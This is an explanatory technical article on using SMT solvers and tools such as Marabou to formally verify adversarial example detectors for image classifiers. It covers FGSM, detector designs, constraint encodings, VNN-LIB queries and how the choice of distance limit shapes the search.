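# Formal verification of adversarial example detectors with SMT solvers

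## Adversarial examples, detectors and constraint solvers

An adversarial example is an input to a machine learning model that someone has altered slightly, often too little for a person to notice, and that the model then gets wrong. For example, an image classifier may label a picture of a stop sign as a speed limit sign after a few pixels are changed, even though a driver would still recognize the stop sign. An adversarial example detector is a program that runs alongside the classifier and labels each input "adversarial" or "normal", so that an operator can reject a suspicious input or pass it to a human. Researchers usually judge detectors by counting their mistakes on a collection of attacked images. Formal verification instead searches for either a mathematical proof that no adversarial example within a stated distance of a normal input gets past the detector, or an example that does.

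The problem is older than modern neural networks. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards institute NIST (2025) traces it to work by Kearns and Li in 1988, followed in 2004 by demonstrations of adversarial examples for spam filters. It became a major research subject around 2013, when two groups independently found an effective way to generate adversarial examples for neural networks.

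### The classifier

Most of the relevant classifiers are feed-forward neural networks, in which numbers pass through a series of layers without looping back. The first layer holds the input, which for a greyscale image is one number per pixel. To compute each number in a later layer, the network takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the previous layer, adds a constant called the bias, and applies a simple function to the result. A very common choice is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which returns z if it is positive and zero otherwise.

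Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) introduced a solver built for such networks in *Reluplex*, where they write the step from one layer to the next as a single formula. If u is the list of values in one layer, W the table of weights and b the list of biases, the next layer holds ReLU(Wu + b), with ReLU applied to each entry. The last layer usually omits ReLU. It has one output per class, and the class with the highest output is the network's answer. Training sets the weights and biases, which then stay fixed, so a trained network is a long but fully specified calculation.

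A toy network shows why this matters for proof. It has one input x, two hidden values ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), and an output equal to the first hidden value minus the second. For x = 3, the hidden values are 3 and 0 and the output is 3. For x = −3, they are 0 and 3 and the output is −3. Trying more numbers suggests that the output always equals the input. Checking two cases, x positive and x not positive, proves it for every x. Verifiers for real networks work in much the same way, but with far more cases.

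### Small changes that alter the answer

Researchers in this field usually measure how slight a change is by the L-infinity distance, the largest change made to any single pixel. The limit on that distance is written ε (epsilon). If ε is 0.01 on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, every pixel can change by up to 0.01 in either direction at the same time. The permitted images fill a box around the original, with one dimension per pixel.

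Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave a simple account of why such a small box can contain errors. Suppose a weighted sum over the 784 pixels of a 28 by 28 image has weights of average size 0.1, and each pixel moves by 0.01, upward where its weight is positive and downward where it is negative. Each pixel adds only about 0.001 to the sum, but all 784 together add 0.01 × 0.1 × 784, or about 0.78, which may well be enough to change which class scores highest. The L-infinity distance remains 0.01, however many pixels the image has.

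The same paper turned this reasoning into an attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). It computes, for every pixel, whether raising or lowering the value would increase the classifier's error, and then moves every pixel by ε in the harmful direction:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(x, y))

Here J is the error (the "loss") that training is meant to reduce, y is the correct label, and ∇ₓ J is the gradient, the rate at which the error changes with each pixel. With ε at 0.25, FGSM gave a simple classifier of handwritten digits an error rate of 99.9%. A stronger network got 89.4% of the altered digits wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6%. A change of 0.25 is visible, but people can still read the digits easily. A much smaller change was enough on photographs. With ε at 0.007, about the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record, a well-known network labelled a panda as a gibbon.

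FGSM computes the gradient only once per image. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), a review, notes that this suits it to tasks that need very large numbers of adversarial examples. Building a training set for a detector is such a task. However, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) points out that the method was "designed to be *fast*, rather than optimal". For each image and each ε, it produces one point of the box, generally a corner, since every pixel moves by the full amount. The box for a 784-pixel image has 2⁷⁸⁴ corners, as well as all its interior points. Later attacks explore more of the box. Iterative methods such as projected gradient descent (PGD) take many small steps and recompute the gradient each time, while DeepFool repeatedly estimates where the nearest boundary between two classes lies and steps toward it.

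### What a detector does and where it attaches

A detector is itself a classifier, with two possible outputs. Designs differ mainly in the input they receive. A detector can take the raw image and ignore the original classifier altogether. It can take the values in one of the classifier's hidden layers, on the theory that an altered image leaves traces there even when its pixels look ordinary. Or it can take the classifier's final outputs, one number per class. Joosse tried all three in *Evaluating Adversarial Attack Detectors using Formal Verification Methods* (2021), the thesis that first applied constraint solvers to detectors. Hidden layers have remained popular. *GraphRectify* (2026), a paper on moving a detector from one network to another, summarises earlier work as showing that hidden layers contain useful signals beyond the classifier's confidence in its answer.

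Two detector designs from 2017 set the pattern for later ones. In *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations*, Metzen, Genewein and colleagues (2017) attached a small neural network as a side branch to a hidden layer of an image classifier. They first trained the classifier normally, then froze its weights and generated one adversarial example from every training image. They trained the branch on this equal mix of normal and adversarial images to output the probability that an input was adversarial. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, the detector labelled more than 80% of test images correctly for every attack that pushed the classifier's own accuracy below 30%, compared with 50% by chance. This was somewhat surprising, because people could not see the changes the attacks made. The branch worked best at a middle layer against FGSM and its iterative versions,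 and at a later layer against DeepFool.

Lu, Issaranon and Forsyth (2017) also used the classifier's internal values in *SafetyNet*. They hypothesized that adversarial examples produce unusual patterns of activity in the late ReLU layers, so SafetyNet records only whether each value in such a layer is above or below a threshold. In Joosse's example, a threshold of 0.43 turns the values (0.2, 0, 0.6, 3.21, 0.3) into the code (0, 0, 1, 1, 0). The finer version uses several thresholds and four symbols instead of two.

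The code then goes to a support vector machine, a type of classifier that computes a score and compares it with zero. In SafetyNet the score depends on how close the new code c lies to stored codes cᵢ from the training set:

f(c) = Σ αᵢ yᵢ exp(−‖c − cᵢ‖² / 2σ²) + b

Each stored code has a label yᵢ (adversarial or normal) and a learned weight αᵢ, and σ controls how quickly the code's influence fades with distance. When σ is small, the score hardly changes unless c is very close to a stored example. Lu and colleagues wanted this because attacks such as FGSM follow gradients, and a score that is flat almost everywhere has almost no gradient to follow. They also argued that the coarse codes would help against unfamiliar attacks, since the detector would have fewer irrelevant details to overfit. In their experiments, SafetyNet generalized to new attacks more reliably than the side-branch detector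 of Metzen and colleagues, which was easily evaded by attacks absent from its training.

### Counting a detector's mistakes

Both teams reported the kind of results that the field still uses. To produce them, researchers take a test set of normal images, generate attacked versions, run the detector on all the images and sort the outcomes into the four categories of a confusion matrix. By convention, "positive" means that the detector raised the alarm, as with a medical test.

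| | Input is adversarial (classifier gets it wrong) | Input is normal (classifier gets it right) |
|---|---|---|
| Detector flags it as adversarial | True positive (TP) | False positive (FP) |
| Detector passes it as normal | False negative (FN) | True negative (TN) |

Three summary figures follow from the counts:

- Accuracy = (TP + TN) / (TP + FP + FN + TN)
- False positive rate = FP / (FP + TN)
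- False negative rate = FN / (TP + FN)

Suppose a detector is tested on 1,000 adversarial and 1,000 normal images, and it misses 50 adversarial images and wrongly flags 20 normal ones. Its accuracy is 96.5%, its false negative rate is 5% and its false positive rate is 2%. Accuracy is a fair summary only when the two groups are of similar size. If one input in a hundred were adversarial, a detector that never flagged anything would be 99% accurate but would catch no attacks. The relative importance of the two error rates depends on the application. Where security is critical, an operator may accept false alarms but not missed attacks.

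The left-hand column has a deeper problem. Normal images come from a data set, but adversarial ones in practice come from whichever attacks the tester chose to run. A false negative rate of 5% means that the detector missed 5% of the images those attacks produced. It doesn't measure how the detector performs on the rest of the box around each normal image.

Early work showed that a detector trained on one attack can miss images from another. Metzen and colleagues trained a detector on FGSM images made from ten classes of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and it was 89% accurate on new FGSM images. It was only 61% accurate on images from the version of DeepFool that limits the overall (Euclidean) size of the change. A detector trained on DeepFool instead was between 81% and 88% accurate on all five attacks tested, but on CIFAR-10 the detectors trained on DeepFool carried over badly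 to other attacks. Detectors trained on large changes also tended to miss smaller ones from the same attack. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), another review, reports the same weakness in a separately developed detector, which also failed to carry over from FGSM to an attack known as JSMA.

Researchers have responded by testing detectors on attacks left out of training. *FeatureLens* (2025) uses 16 combinations in which the training and test attacks differ, because deployed detectors will probably encounter changes unlike those they learned from. *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (2026) still trains and tests a separate detector for each attack in its standard setting, but adds a second setting that tests a detector trained only on PGD on four other attacks.

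Such tests do expose weak detectors. *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026) tested detectors trained on FGSM and PGD images on four attacks not used in training. The paper's own method was right at least 93.5% of the time, while one rival never exceeded 49.5%, which is no better than guessing. Another rival scored between 71% and 91%, but dropped to between 51% and 64% when the attacked images also came from a different network. Even a detector that does well on every attack tested may fail against a new method, or against an attacker who knows how the detector works, and published detectors have often failed in this way.

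### Asking a solver instead

Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) offers a way to check the whole box. An SMT solver takes a query, which is a set of constraints on some unknowns, and either finds values that meet all of them or proves that no such values exist. The "theories" define what symbols such as + and ≤ mean. For neural networks, the relevant theory is linear real arithmetic, in which the unknowns are real numbers that can be added, compared and multiplied by constants, but not by each other. The weighted sums in a trained network fit this theory because the weights are constants. ReLU is not linear, but it consists of two straight pieces, and a solver can treat each as linear.

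Joosse gives a query small enough to solve by hand:

- x ≤ y + 2
- y ≥ 5
- y < 9

It is satisfiable, which means at least one solution exists, such as x = 8 and y = 6. Suppose someone wants to know whether x must be below 11 whenever these three constraints hold. Barrett, Tinelli and colleagues (2025) explain the standard trick in their beginners' tutorial, *Satisfiability Modulo Theories*, which is to add the opposite of the claim and ask for a solution. Here that means adding x ≥ 11. But x is at most y + 2, and y is less than 9, so x must be less than 11. The four constraints together are therefore unsatisfiable, and the claim is true for every pair of numbers that satisfies the original three.

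There are infinitely many such pairs, and the argument did not examine any of them individually. A tester who tried a million random pairs and never saw x reach 11 would have good reason to believe the claim, but could not rule out an exception among the pairs not tried. Adversarial examples are exceptions of this kind, and an attacker needs only one, even though they may be very rare among the images in a box.

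For a detector, the claim to prove is that it flags every misclassified input in the box of inputs within ε of a given normal image. The query is the negation of this claim, that the box contains an input the classifier gets wrong and the detector passes. If the query is satisfiable, the solver returns the pixel values of such a false negative, which anyone can check by running the classifier and detector on it. If the query is unsatisfiable, the box contains no undetected adversarial examples. No attack can find one there, including FGSM, DeepFool and attacks not yet invented, because the query describes the errors themselves, regardless of how they are produced.

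The guarantee covers only one box around one normal image, for one classifier and one detector, and it assumes that the solver and the query are free of mistakes. To rate a detector as a whole, Joosse repeated the query around many normal images and counted how many had an undetected error nearby. This rating still depends on which normal images are sampled, but each query covers every possible attack within its box. Computation is another limit. NIST describes SMT-based verification as a method for small feed-forward networks. Later tools that use other techniques have handled larger networks, but NIST still lists poor scalability among the main limits of formal verification.

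## Writing the classifier and the detector as constraints

To search a box of inputs, a solver needs the whole calculation written as variables and constraints, including every trained weight. The encoding is much the same for most properties of neural networks. *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (Urban and Miné, 2021) gives it in four lines for a network whose single output should always be positive. The first line limits the inputs to a range, the second gives the weighted sum at each neuron, the third applies ReLU, and the fourth negates the property by requiring the output to be zero or less.

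Joosse applied this method to two programs, the classifier and the detector, in a single query. Both calculations have to start from the same pixel variables because a false negative is a single image that fools the classifier and passes the detector. Separate queries might return one image that fools the classifier and a different image that passes the detector.

### The classifier

Joosse's classifier recognises handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection of 28 by 28 greyscale images. It has 784 inputs, one hidden layer of 32 ReLU neurons and ten outputs, one score per digit.

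The encoding has one variable xᵢ for each pixel. If nᵢ is the value of that pixel in the normal image, two inequalities keep the variable within the distance limit:

nᵢ − ε ≤ xᵢ ≤ nᵢ + ε

Here nᵢ and ε are known numbers, and Joosse set ε to 0.002. These inequalities do not keep a pixel between 0 and 1, and Joosse lists no other constraints on the pixels, so a solver could return an image with a pixel slightly darker than black. Attacks usually avoid this by clipping their results to the valid range. *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (Carlini, Katz and colleagues, 2017) describes a version of FGSM that does this. A query can keep pixels in the valid range with two more inequalities per pixel.

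Each hidden neuron gets two variables, aⱼ for its value before ReLU and rⱼ for its value after. Katz and colleagues introduced this split in Reluplex. The first variable connects the neuron to the layer before it and the second to the layer after it:

aⱼ = Wⱼ,₁x₁ + Wⱼ,₂x₂ + … + Wⱼ,₇₈₄x₇₈₄ + bⱼ

rⱼ = ReLU(aⱼ)

The first equation is linear, but the second is not. For a general-purpose SMT solver, the second can be written as an "or": either aⱼ ≤ 0 and rⱼ = 0, or aⱼ ≥ 0 and rⱼ = aⱼ. A network with n ReLU neurons then has up to 2ⁿ combinations of cases, and Katz and colleagues report that this encoding is practical only for very small networks. Reluplex and its successor Marabou, which Joosse used, instead accept ReLU constraints directly, so they can postpone the choice between the two cases and often avoid it.

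The output layer has no ReLU, so each digit's score needs only one variable:

sₖ = Vₖ,₁r₁ + Vₖ,₂r₂ + … + Vₖ,₃₂r₃₂ + cₖ

Once the pixel values are fixed, these constraints force every other variable to take the value the network would compute, so the solver can choose only the image.

### Attaching the detector

A detector that is itself a neural network has the same kind of encoding, with its own variables. What remains is to connect its inputs, here called tⱼ, to the right part of the classifier. Joosse does this with one linking equation per detector input:

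- If the detector reads the image, tᵢ = xᵢ for each of the 784 pixels.
- If it reads the hidden layer, tⱼ = rⱼ for each of the 32 neurons, using the values after ReLU.
- If it reads the output layer, tₖ = sₖ for each of the ten scores.

Joosse illustrates the full encoding with a detector that takes the classifier's hidden layer as input and has 32 ReLU neurons of its own. It has two outputs, d₀ for "normal" and d₁ for "adversarial", and the higher one determines the label. The constraints below use pⱼ and qⱼ for the detector's hidden values before and after ReLU.

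| Part of the query | Constraint | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Distance limit | nᵢ − ε ≤ xᵢ ≤ nᵢ + ε | 784 pairs |
| Classifier, hidden layer | aⱼ = weighted sum of the x's + bias | 32 |
| | rⱼ = ReLU(aⱼ) | 32 |
| Classifier, scores | sₖ = weighted sum of the r's + bias | 10 |
| Link | tⱼ = rⱼ | 32 |
| Detector, hidden layer | pⱼ = weighted sum of the t's + bias | 32 |
| | qⱼ = ReLU(pⱼ) | 32 |
| Detector, outputs | d₀, d₁ = weighted sums of the q's + bias | 2 |

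This makes 956 variables. The linking equations only rename existing values, so a program can drop the t's and use the r's directly, as Joosse's did, which leaves 924. In general, the encoding needs at most two variables per node of the two networks, so the number of variables grows linearly with the number of nodes. The total length of the equations can grow faster, since each one contains a weight for every value in the previous layer. The classifier's hidden layer has only 32 equations, but they contain 32 × 784 = 25,088 weights. In the worst case, the time needed to solve the query grows exponentially with the number of ReLUs.

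A linear support vector machine is much simpler to attach. It computes one weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, flags the input if the result is above zero and passes it otherwise. If it reads the hidden layer, its score is

f = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + w₃₂r₃₂ + b

and the whole detector becomes a single inequality, f > 0 for an image that it flags or f ≤ 0 for one that it passes. The classifier's 858 variables are enough, and there are no further ReLUs.

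### The two queries

The constraints so far describe what the two programs compute on images in the box. The last few define the kind of mistake the solver should look for. Let y be the right digit, taken from the label of the normal image. We assume y is right for every image in the box, which is reasonable when the changes are too small to see.

For a false positive, the classifier must be right and the detector must raise the alarm:

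- sᵢ < s_y for each of the nine digits i other than y
- d₀ < d₁

The nine inequalities require the correct digit to score higher than each of the others, and the tenth requires the detector to flag the image. All ten have to hold at once, so a single query is enough.

For a false negative, the classifier must be wrong, and that is harder to write. "Wrong" means that one of nine other digits wins, which is a disjunction, a list of alternatives joined by "or". Joosse's queries were lists of constraints that must all hold together, so the thesis copies the whole encoding nine times, once for each wrong digit k, and adds to each copy:

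- sᵢ < sₖ for each of the nine digits i other than k
- d₁ < d₀

If any of the nine copies is satisfiable, its solution is a false negative. If all nine are unsatisfiable, the box contains no false negatives, apart from possible ties. The search can stop at the first satisfiable copy, but proving there are no false negatives requires checking all nine. Evaluating one detector on 200 normal images therefore takes 200 false positive queries and up to 1,800 false negative queries.

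Carlini and colleagues also took the nine wrong digits one at a time, in a study of classifiers without detectors. They wanted the closest adversarial example for each wrong digit, so they needed nine separate answers per image. Joosse needed only to know whether an adversarial example exists for any of the nine digits. If any wrong digit scores higher than the right one, the classifier has made a mistake, whichever digit scores highest overall, so the single inequality sₖ > s_y could replace all nine inequalities in copy k.

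Newer tools make the copying unnecessary. The exact procedure in *Marabou 2.0* handles disjunctions (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024), so one query can contain "s₀ > s_y or s₁ > s_y or …" for all nine wrong digits. The solver may still have to work through nine cases, but it can process the shared part of the query once.

Neither query requires the classifier to classify the normal image correctly. If the classifier misclassifies that image and the detector passes it, the unaltered image satisfies the false negative query. A researcher who wants to count only errors caused by alterations has to exclude such images beforehand.

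### A two-input example

A network with two inputs is small enough to solve by hand. Let the inputs be x₁ and x₂, and let the only hidden neuron compute

h = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

There are two classes. The right class always scores 0.1 and the wrong class scores h, so the classifier makes a mistake when h is above 0.1. The detector reads the hidden layer and flags the input when h is above 0.15. The normal input, (0.50, 0.45), has an h of 0.05, so the classifier gets it right and the detector doesn't flag it.

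With only one wrong class, the false negative query needs just one copy:

- 0.50 − ε ≤ x₁ ≤ 0.50 + ε
- 0.45 − ε ≤ x₂ ≤ 0.45 + ε
- h = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)
- h > 0.1 (the classifier is wrong)
- h ≤ 0.15 (the detector passes the input)

If the distance limit ε is 0.02, then x₁ is at most 0.52 and x₂ is at least 0.43, so h is at most 0.09. This contradicts h > 0.1, so the query is unsatisfiable. No input in the box fools the classifier, so this result does not depend on the detector.

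With a limit of 0.03, x₁ can reach 0.53 and x₂ can fall to 0.42. At that point h is 0.11, which is above 0.1 but not above 0.15. The query is satisfiable, and (0.53, 0.42) is a false negative.

The false positive query requires h to be both below 0.1 and above 0.15. No input can satisfy this, so this detector has no false positives at any distance.

The example also shows how a solver can find an undetected adversarial input that an attack misses. With a limit of 0.06, FGSM would raise x₁ and lower x₂ by the full amount, because both changes increase the wrong class's score. The result is (0.56, 0.39), where h is 0.17 and the detector raises the alarm. A tester who ran only this attack would record a success for the detector. But (0.53, 0.42) is also in the box, and the solver would return it or another input with h between 0.1 and 0.15.

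### Ties and strict inequalities

If ε is exactly 0.025, the largest possible h is 0.525 − 0.425 = 0.1, at which the two classes tie. Whether this counts as a mistake depends on how the program breaks ties. The query above is unsatisfiable because it uses the strict inequality h > 0.1. With h ≥ 0.1, it would have one solution, the tie.

Joosse's classifier breaks ties arbitrarily, but the thesis excludes ties between the detector's two outputs because they would make the decision uncertain. Near-ties remain in the search, since an attack succeeds however narrowly the image passes. For the support vector machine, by contrast, a score of exactly zero means "normal" by definition, so the inequality for passing an image is f ≤ 0 rather than f < 0.

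The strict inequalities leave a small gap in the false negative query. If two wrong digits tie for the highest score, the classifier is wrong whichever one it picks, but the image satisfies none of the nine copies of the query, because each requires one digit to score higher than all the others. The image does satisfy the shorter version with sₖ > s_y.

Some solvers accept only =, ≤ and ≥. Katz and colleagues describe Reluplex with these three, and note that extended versions of its underlying algorithm can handle strict inequalities. Without such an extension, a user can either replace "<" with "≤" or require a small margin, such as h ≥ 0.1001. Replacing "<" with "≤" allows ties, so the solver may return a tie that is not a real error, but an "unsatisfiable" result holds however ties are broken. Requiring a margin ensures that any solution is a real error, but the proof no longer covers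 errors with a smaller margin. The first option is safer for someone who wants to prove that the detector misses nothing.

### Giving both networks to a solver

A verification tool usually reads the network from one file and the property from another. For some years VNN-LIB, the common format for properties, assumed a single network with one input and one output. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) report in *VNN-LIB 2.0* that researchers with several networks first had to merge them into one file. For a detector, that would mean building a combined network that outputs both the digit scores and the detector's scores. Roy and colleagues object that the merged file is not what runs in practice, so the proof is about a different object.

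Marabou users can load several networks in a Python program and add constraints between their variables. Linking a detector to a classifier takes this kind of constraint. Wu and colleagues describe one study that joined a classifier to an image generator to check whether changes such as different weather could alter the classifier's answer. Another joined several copies of a robot's control network, one per time step, to find situations in which the robot would go round in circles forever.

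VNN-LIB 2.0 makes such queries part of the standard. A query can declare several networks, refer to the values in their hidden layers and combine constraints with "or". It also allows both strict and non-strict comparisons. Apart from an opening line with the version number, the false negative query for the two-input example, with a limit of 0.03, could look like this:

```
(declare-network classifier
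  (declare-input X real [2])
  (declare-hidden H real [1] "hidden")
  (declare-output S real [2]))
(declare-network detector
  (declare-input T real [1])
  (declare-output F real [1]))
(assert (== T[0] H[0]))
(assert (and (>= X[0] 0.47) (<= X[0] 0.53)))
(assert (and (>= X[1] 0.42) (<= X[1] 0.48)))
(assert (> S[1] S[0]))
(assert (<= F[0] 0.0))
```

Indices start at zero, so X[0] is x₁. S[0] is the score of the right class, S[1] is the score of the wrong class, and F is the detector's score, h − 0.15. The first "assert" line is the linking equation, the next two are the box, and the last two describe the mistake. The weights stay in the network files. The word "real" lets the solver treat all values as exact real numbers, although computers run networks in rounded arithmetic. The standard allows a solver to declare that it supports only single networks, so not every tool has to accept a query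 like this one.

### Which detectors can be encoded

Linear constraints and case splits can express any detector built from weighted sums and functions made of finitely many straight pieces. Linear support vector machines and ReLU networks qualify, and so do convolutional layers, which are weighted sums over small patches of an image. Many image networks also use max-pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each patch. Carlini and colleagues showed that ReLU can express this too:

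max(x, y) = ReLU(x − y) + y

The maximum of two values can be written with a ReLU as max(x, y) = ReLU(x − y) + y. If x is 5 and y is 3, this gives 2 + 3 = 5, and if x is 3 and y is 5, it gives 0 + 5 = 5. Finding the largest of four values takes three such steps, so pooling a 28 by 28 image in 2 by 2 patches adds 196 × 3 = 588 ReLUs. Carlini and colleagues warn that extra ReLUs slow the solver, and they did not test pooling layers. They write absolute values in a similar way, as |x| = ReLU(2x) − x, which would work for a detector that sums the absolute differences between two sets of values. Marabou 2.0 accepts maximum and absolute value directly, along with rounding and clipping.

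The thresholded codes in SafetyNet can also be written as constraints. With a threshold of 0.43, either rⱼ > 0.43 and the code value cⱼ = 1, or rⱼ ≤ 0.43 and cⱼ = 0. With 32 hidden neurons, there are 2³² (about 4.3 billion) possible codes. However, the solver doesn't need to split on a neuron whose value stays on one side of the threshold throughout the box, and in a small box this may be true of most neurons.

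SafetyNet's next stage is harder to encode because its support vector machine uses a radial basis function (RBF) kernel. This kernel is the exponential of a squared distance in the scoring formula above, and neither squares nor exponentials of unknown values are linear. In principle, a solver could still handle the kernel exactly when the codes contain only zeros and ones. The squared distance between two such codes is the number of places where they differ, so with 32 neurons the exponential can take only 33 values, and the solver could treat each as a case. But every stored code would need its own set of cases, and a detector may store thousands of codes. Joosse avoided the problem by testing a linear support vector machine that takes the ReLU values directly as input, without thresholds or the kernel. The thesis's results for this machine therefore don't automatically apply to SafetyNet.

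Softmax, the function that turns a network's scores into probabilities, causes trouble only in some detectors. It gives class k the probability

exp(sₖ) / (exp(s₀) + exp(s₁) + … + exp(s₉))

A higher score always means a higher probability, so a query about which digit the classifier picks can skip softmax and compare the scores directly. A detector with two outputs and a fixed cut-off does not need softmax either. It gives "adversarial" a probability above 0.9 exactly when d₁ − d₀ is greater than ln 9 (about 2.2), which is a linear inequality. But a detector that flags an image whenever the classifier's top probability falls below 0.9 depends on all ten exponentials, and no finite set of linear constraints reproduces it exactly.

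Detectors based on density estimates pose similar difficulties. They measure how common an image's internal values are among normal images and flag images whose values are rare. A typical estimate adds up one RBF term for each stored image. A simpler one fits a bell curve to the values, which involves squares and products of unknowns. The exact procedure in Marabou 2.0 does not cover softmax, products of two unknowns, or the smooth functions sigmoid and tanh, which some networks use instead of ReLU.

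For such functions, a solver can use an approximation, usually by enclosing the curve between straight lines, so that the constraints allow every value the function can take and some that it cannot. If the looser query is unsatisfiable, so is the exact one, and the proof is valid. If it is satisfiable, the solution may be spurious and has to be checked by running the real classifier and detector on it. If it is spurious, the solver can tighten the lines and try again. Marabou 2.0 has a similar procedure for sigmoid and tanh.

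Tighter approximations can require much larger encodings. Urban and Miné describe the earliest work of this type, by Pulina and Tacchella, which replaced each sigmoid with a series of short segments. In a network with only three hidden neurons, making the approximation ten times more precise made the encoding a hundred times larger.

Randomised detectors raise a different problem because the image alone does not determine their output. Some add random noise to an image several times and check whether the classifier's answer changes, so they may flag an image on one run and pass it on the next. One remedy is to fix the random numbers in advance, but the proof then covers only those numbers. Another is to treat the noise as an additional unknown within known limits. An "unsatisfiable" answer would then mean that the detector catches every misclassified image in the box whatever the noise, which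 is a very strong guarantee and probably a rare one. A "satisfiable" answer would mean only that some misclassified image passes the detector with some noise, and would not show how likely that noise is.

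## How the distance limit shapes the search

Both queries treat the normal image's label as correct for every image in the box, which is safe only if the box is small. Without a distance limit, a solver searching for mistakes around a picture of a 1 could report a picture of a 7 as a mistake even though the classifier correctly labels it a 7.

The label must fail once the limit reaches half the L-infinity distance between two normal images with different labels, because the image halfway between them then lies in both boxes and would need two labels. For almost any pair of different handwritten digits, some pixel is nearly black in one and nearly white in the other. The distance between them is then close to 1, so the label can't be trusted at limits of about 0.5 or more.

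Even with a small distance limit, a verifier can report errors that are not really errors. In *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks*, Afzal, Gupta and colleagues checked by hand 695 altered digits that a verifier had returned as errors of one MNIST classifier at a limit of 0.03. In 79 of them, or about 11%, the classifier's new answer was a reasonable reading of the image. Some of the original images were already ambiguous, such as a 0 that also looks like a 6, and lowering the limit does not fix that. When a detector is being verified, such an image can be counted as a false negative even though the classifier's answer was defensible and the detector was right to pass it. Afzal and colleagues reduced the problem by accepting several labels for an ambiguous original, using every label that at least three of nine other classifiers agreed on. When the verifier searched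 only for answers outside that set, the doubtful cases fell to 22 of 682.

The limit also determines how much work the solver has to do. If each pixel can move by at most ε, the value of a first-layer neuron before ReLU can move by at most

ε × (|Wⱼ,₁| + |Wⱼ,₂| + … + |Wⱼ,₇₈₄|)

in either direction. With 784 weights of average size 0.1, this is about 0.16 for a limit of 0.002 and 7.8 for a limit of 0.1. A neuron whose value is 1 at the normal image therefore stays positive throughout the smaller box, and its ReLU is just a linear equation there. In the larger box it may be positive or negative, and the solver may have to consider both cases.

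Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, measured how much time a verifier saves by calculating the neurons' ranges only for images in the box. Their verifier uses an optimiser for linear constraints in which some unknowns must be whole numbers, and each unsettled ReLU adds one such unknown. On an MNIST classifier with a limit of 0.1, it took an average of 3.5 seconds per image. When they calculated the ranges for all valid images instead, the average rose to 58 seconds and the optimiser had to examine about 650 subproblems per image instead of two, even though the final search covered the same box.

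### Distances a solver can handle

The L-infinity limit is the easiest to encode because it treats each pixel separately, with two inequalities, xᵢ ≥ nᵢ − ε and xᵢ ≤ nᵢ + ε. Keeping pixels between 0 and 1 doesn't require more inequalities. Since nᵢ and ε are known, a program can replace a lower bound below 0 with 0 and an upper bound above 1 with 1. Joosse's queries don't keep pixels between 0 and 1, but this probably matters little for dark pixels. Joosse had added random noise of up to 0.2 to every pixel, so only about one black background pixel in a hundred would end up within 0.002 of zero.

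The L1 distance, also called Manhattan distance, is the sum of the changes to all the pixels. Under an L1 limit of 1, an attacker can change one pixel from black to white or spread the same total over hundreds of pixels. The constraint is

|x₁ − n₁| + |x₂ − n₂| + … + |x₇₈₄ − n₇₈₄| ≤ ε

Carlini and colleagues encoded the L1 distance for Reluplex by writing each absolute value as |x| = ReLU(2x) − x. If x is 3, the formula gives 6 − 3 = 3, and if x is −3, it gives 0 + 3 = 3. The encoding adds one ReLU per pixel, or 784 for an MNIST image, while Joosse's classifier has only 32 in total. For each of ten images, Carlini and colleagues searched for the nearest adversarial example classified as each of the nine wrong digits. On a normally trained network, Reluplex finished 38 of these 90 searches with the L-infinity distance but only six with L1. The L1 searches were harder partly because of the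 extra ReLUs and partly because they started from larger distances and needed more steps.

An upper limit on L1 distance does not actually need those ReLUs. A query can instead add a variable tᵢ for each pixel and require

tᵢ ≥ xᵢ − nᵢ

tᵢ ≥ nᵢ − xᵢ

t₁ + t₂ + … + t₇₈₄ ≤ ε

Each tᵢ is then at least as large as the change to its pixel, so the total change cannot exceed ε. The constraints exclude no image within the limit, because the solver can set each tᵢ equal to the size of the change. They are all linear, and none requires a case split. Tjeng and colleagues likewise report that their optimiser can minimise L1 distance without additional integer variables.

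Euclidean distance is harder. Its limit is

(x₁ − n₁)² + (x₂ − n₂)² + … + (x₇₈₄ − n₇₈₄)² ≤ ε²

which contains squares of unknowns. The permitted images form a ball with a curved surface, while any finite set of linear constraints describes a shape with flat sides. A solver for linear arithmetic can still give partial answers by using boxes. The box that allows every pixel to change by ε contains the whole ball, so a proof for the box also covers the ball. A box that allows only ε/28 per pixel fits inside the ball, because changing all 784 pixels by the same amount d gives a Euclidean distance of 28d. Any error in the small box is therefore within the Euclidean limit. But there is a lot of room between the two boxes, and an error found there may or may not lie in the ball.

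A limit on the number of changed pixels is linear, but searching under it takes a lot of computation. The search region is a collection of boxes, one for each choice of pixels, and the chosen pixels can take any valid value. A 784-pixel image has about 80 million choices of three pixels and 2.4 trillion choices of five. *FocusBranch* (2026) presents a verifier that handles such limits for classifiers. With a time limit of half an hour for most queries, it verified 99.8% of the candidate cases at three pixels and 86.6% at five.

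### Larger and smaller limits

Raising the distance limit ε adds images to the box and removes none. A solution found at one limit therefore works at every larger limit, and a query that is unsatisfiable at one limit is unsatisfiable at every smaller one. This holds for both false negatives and false positives of a detector, because changing ε does not change the rest of the query. Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, prove more generally that an unsatisfiable query remains unsatisfiable when its input or output constraints are tightened.

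Attacks lack this property, called monotonicity. In the two-input example, FGSM with a limit of 0.06 overshoots to an input that the detector catches, but with a limit of 0.03 it lands on the false negative (0.53, 0.42). A tester who tried only the larger limit would wrongly conclude that the detector was safe at both.

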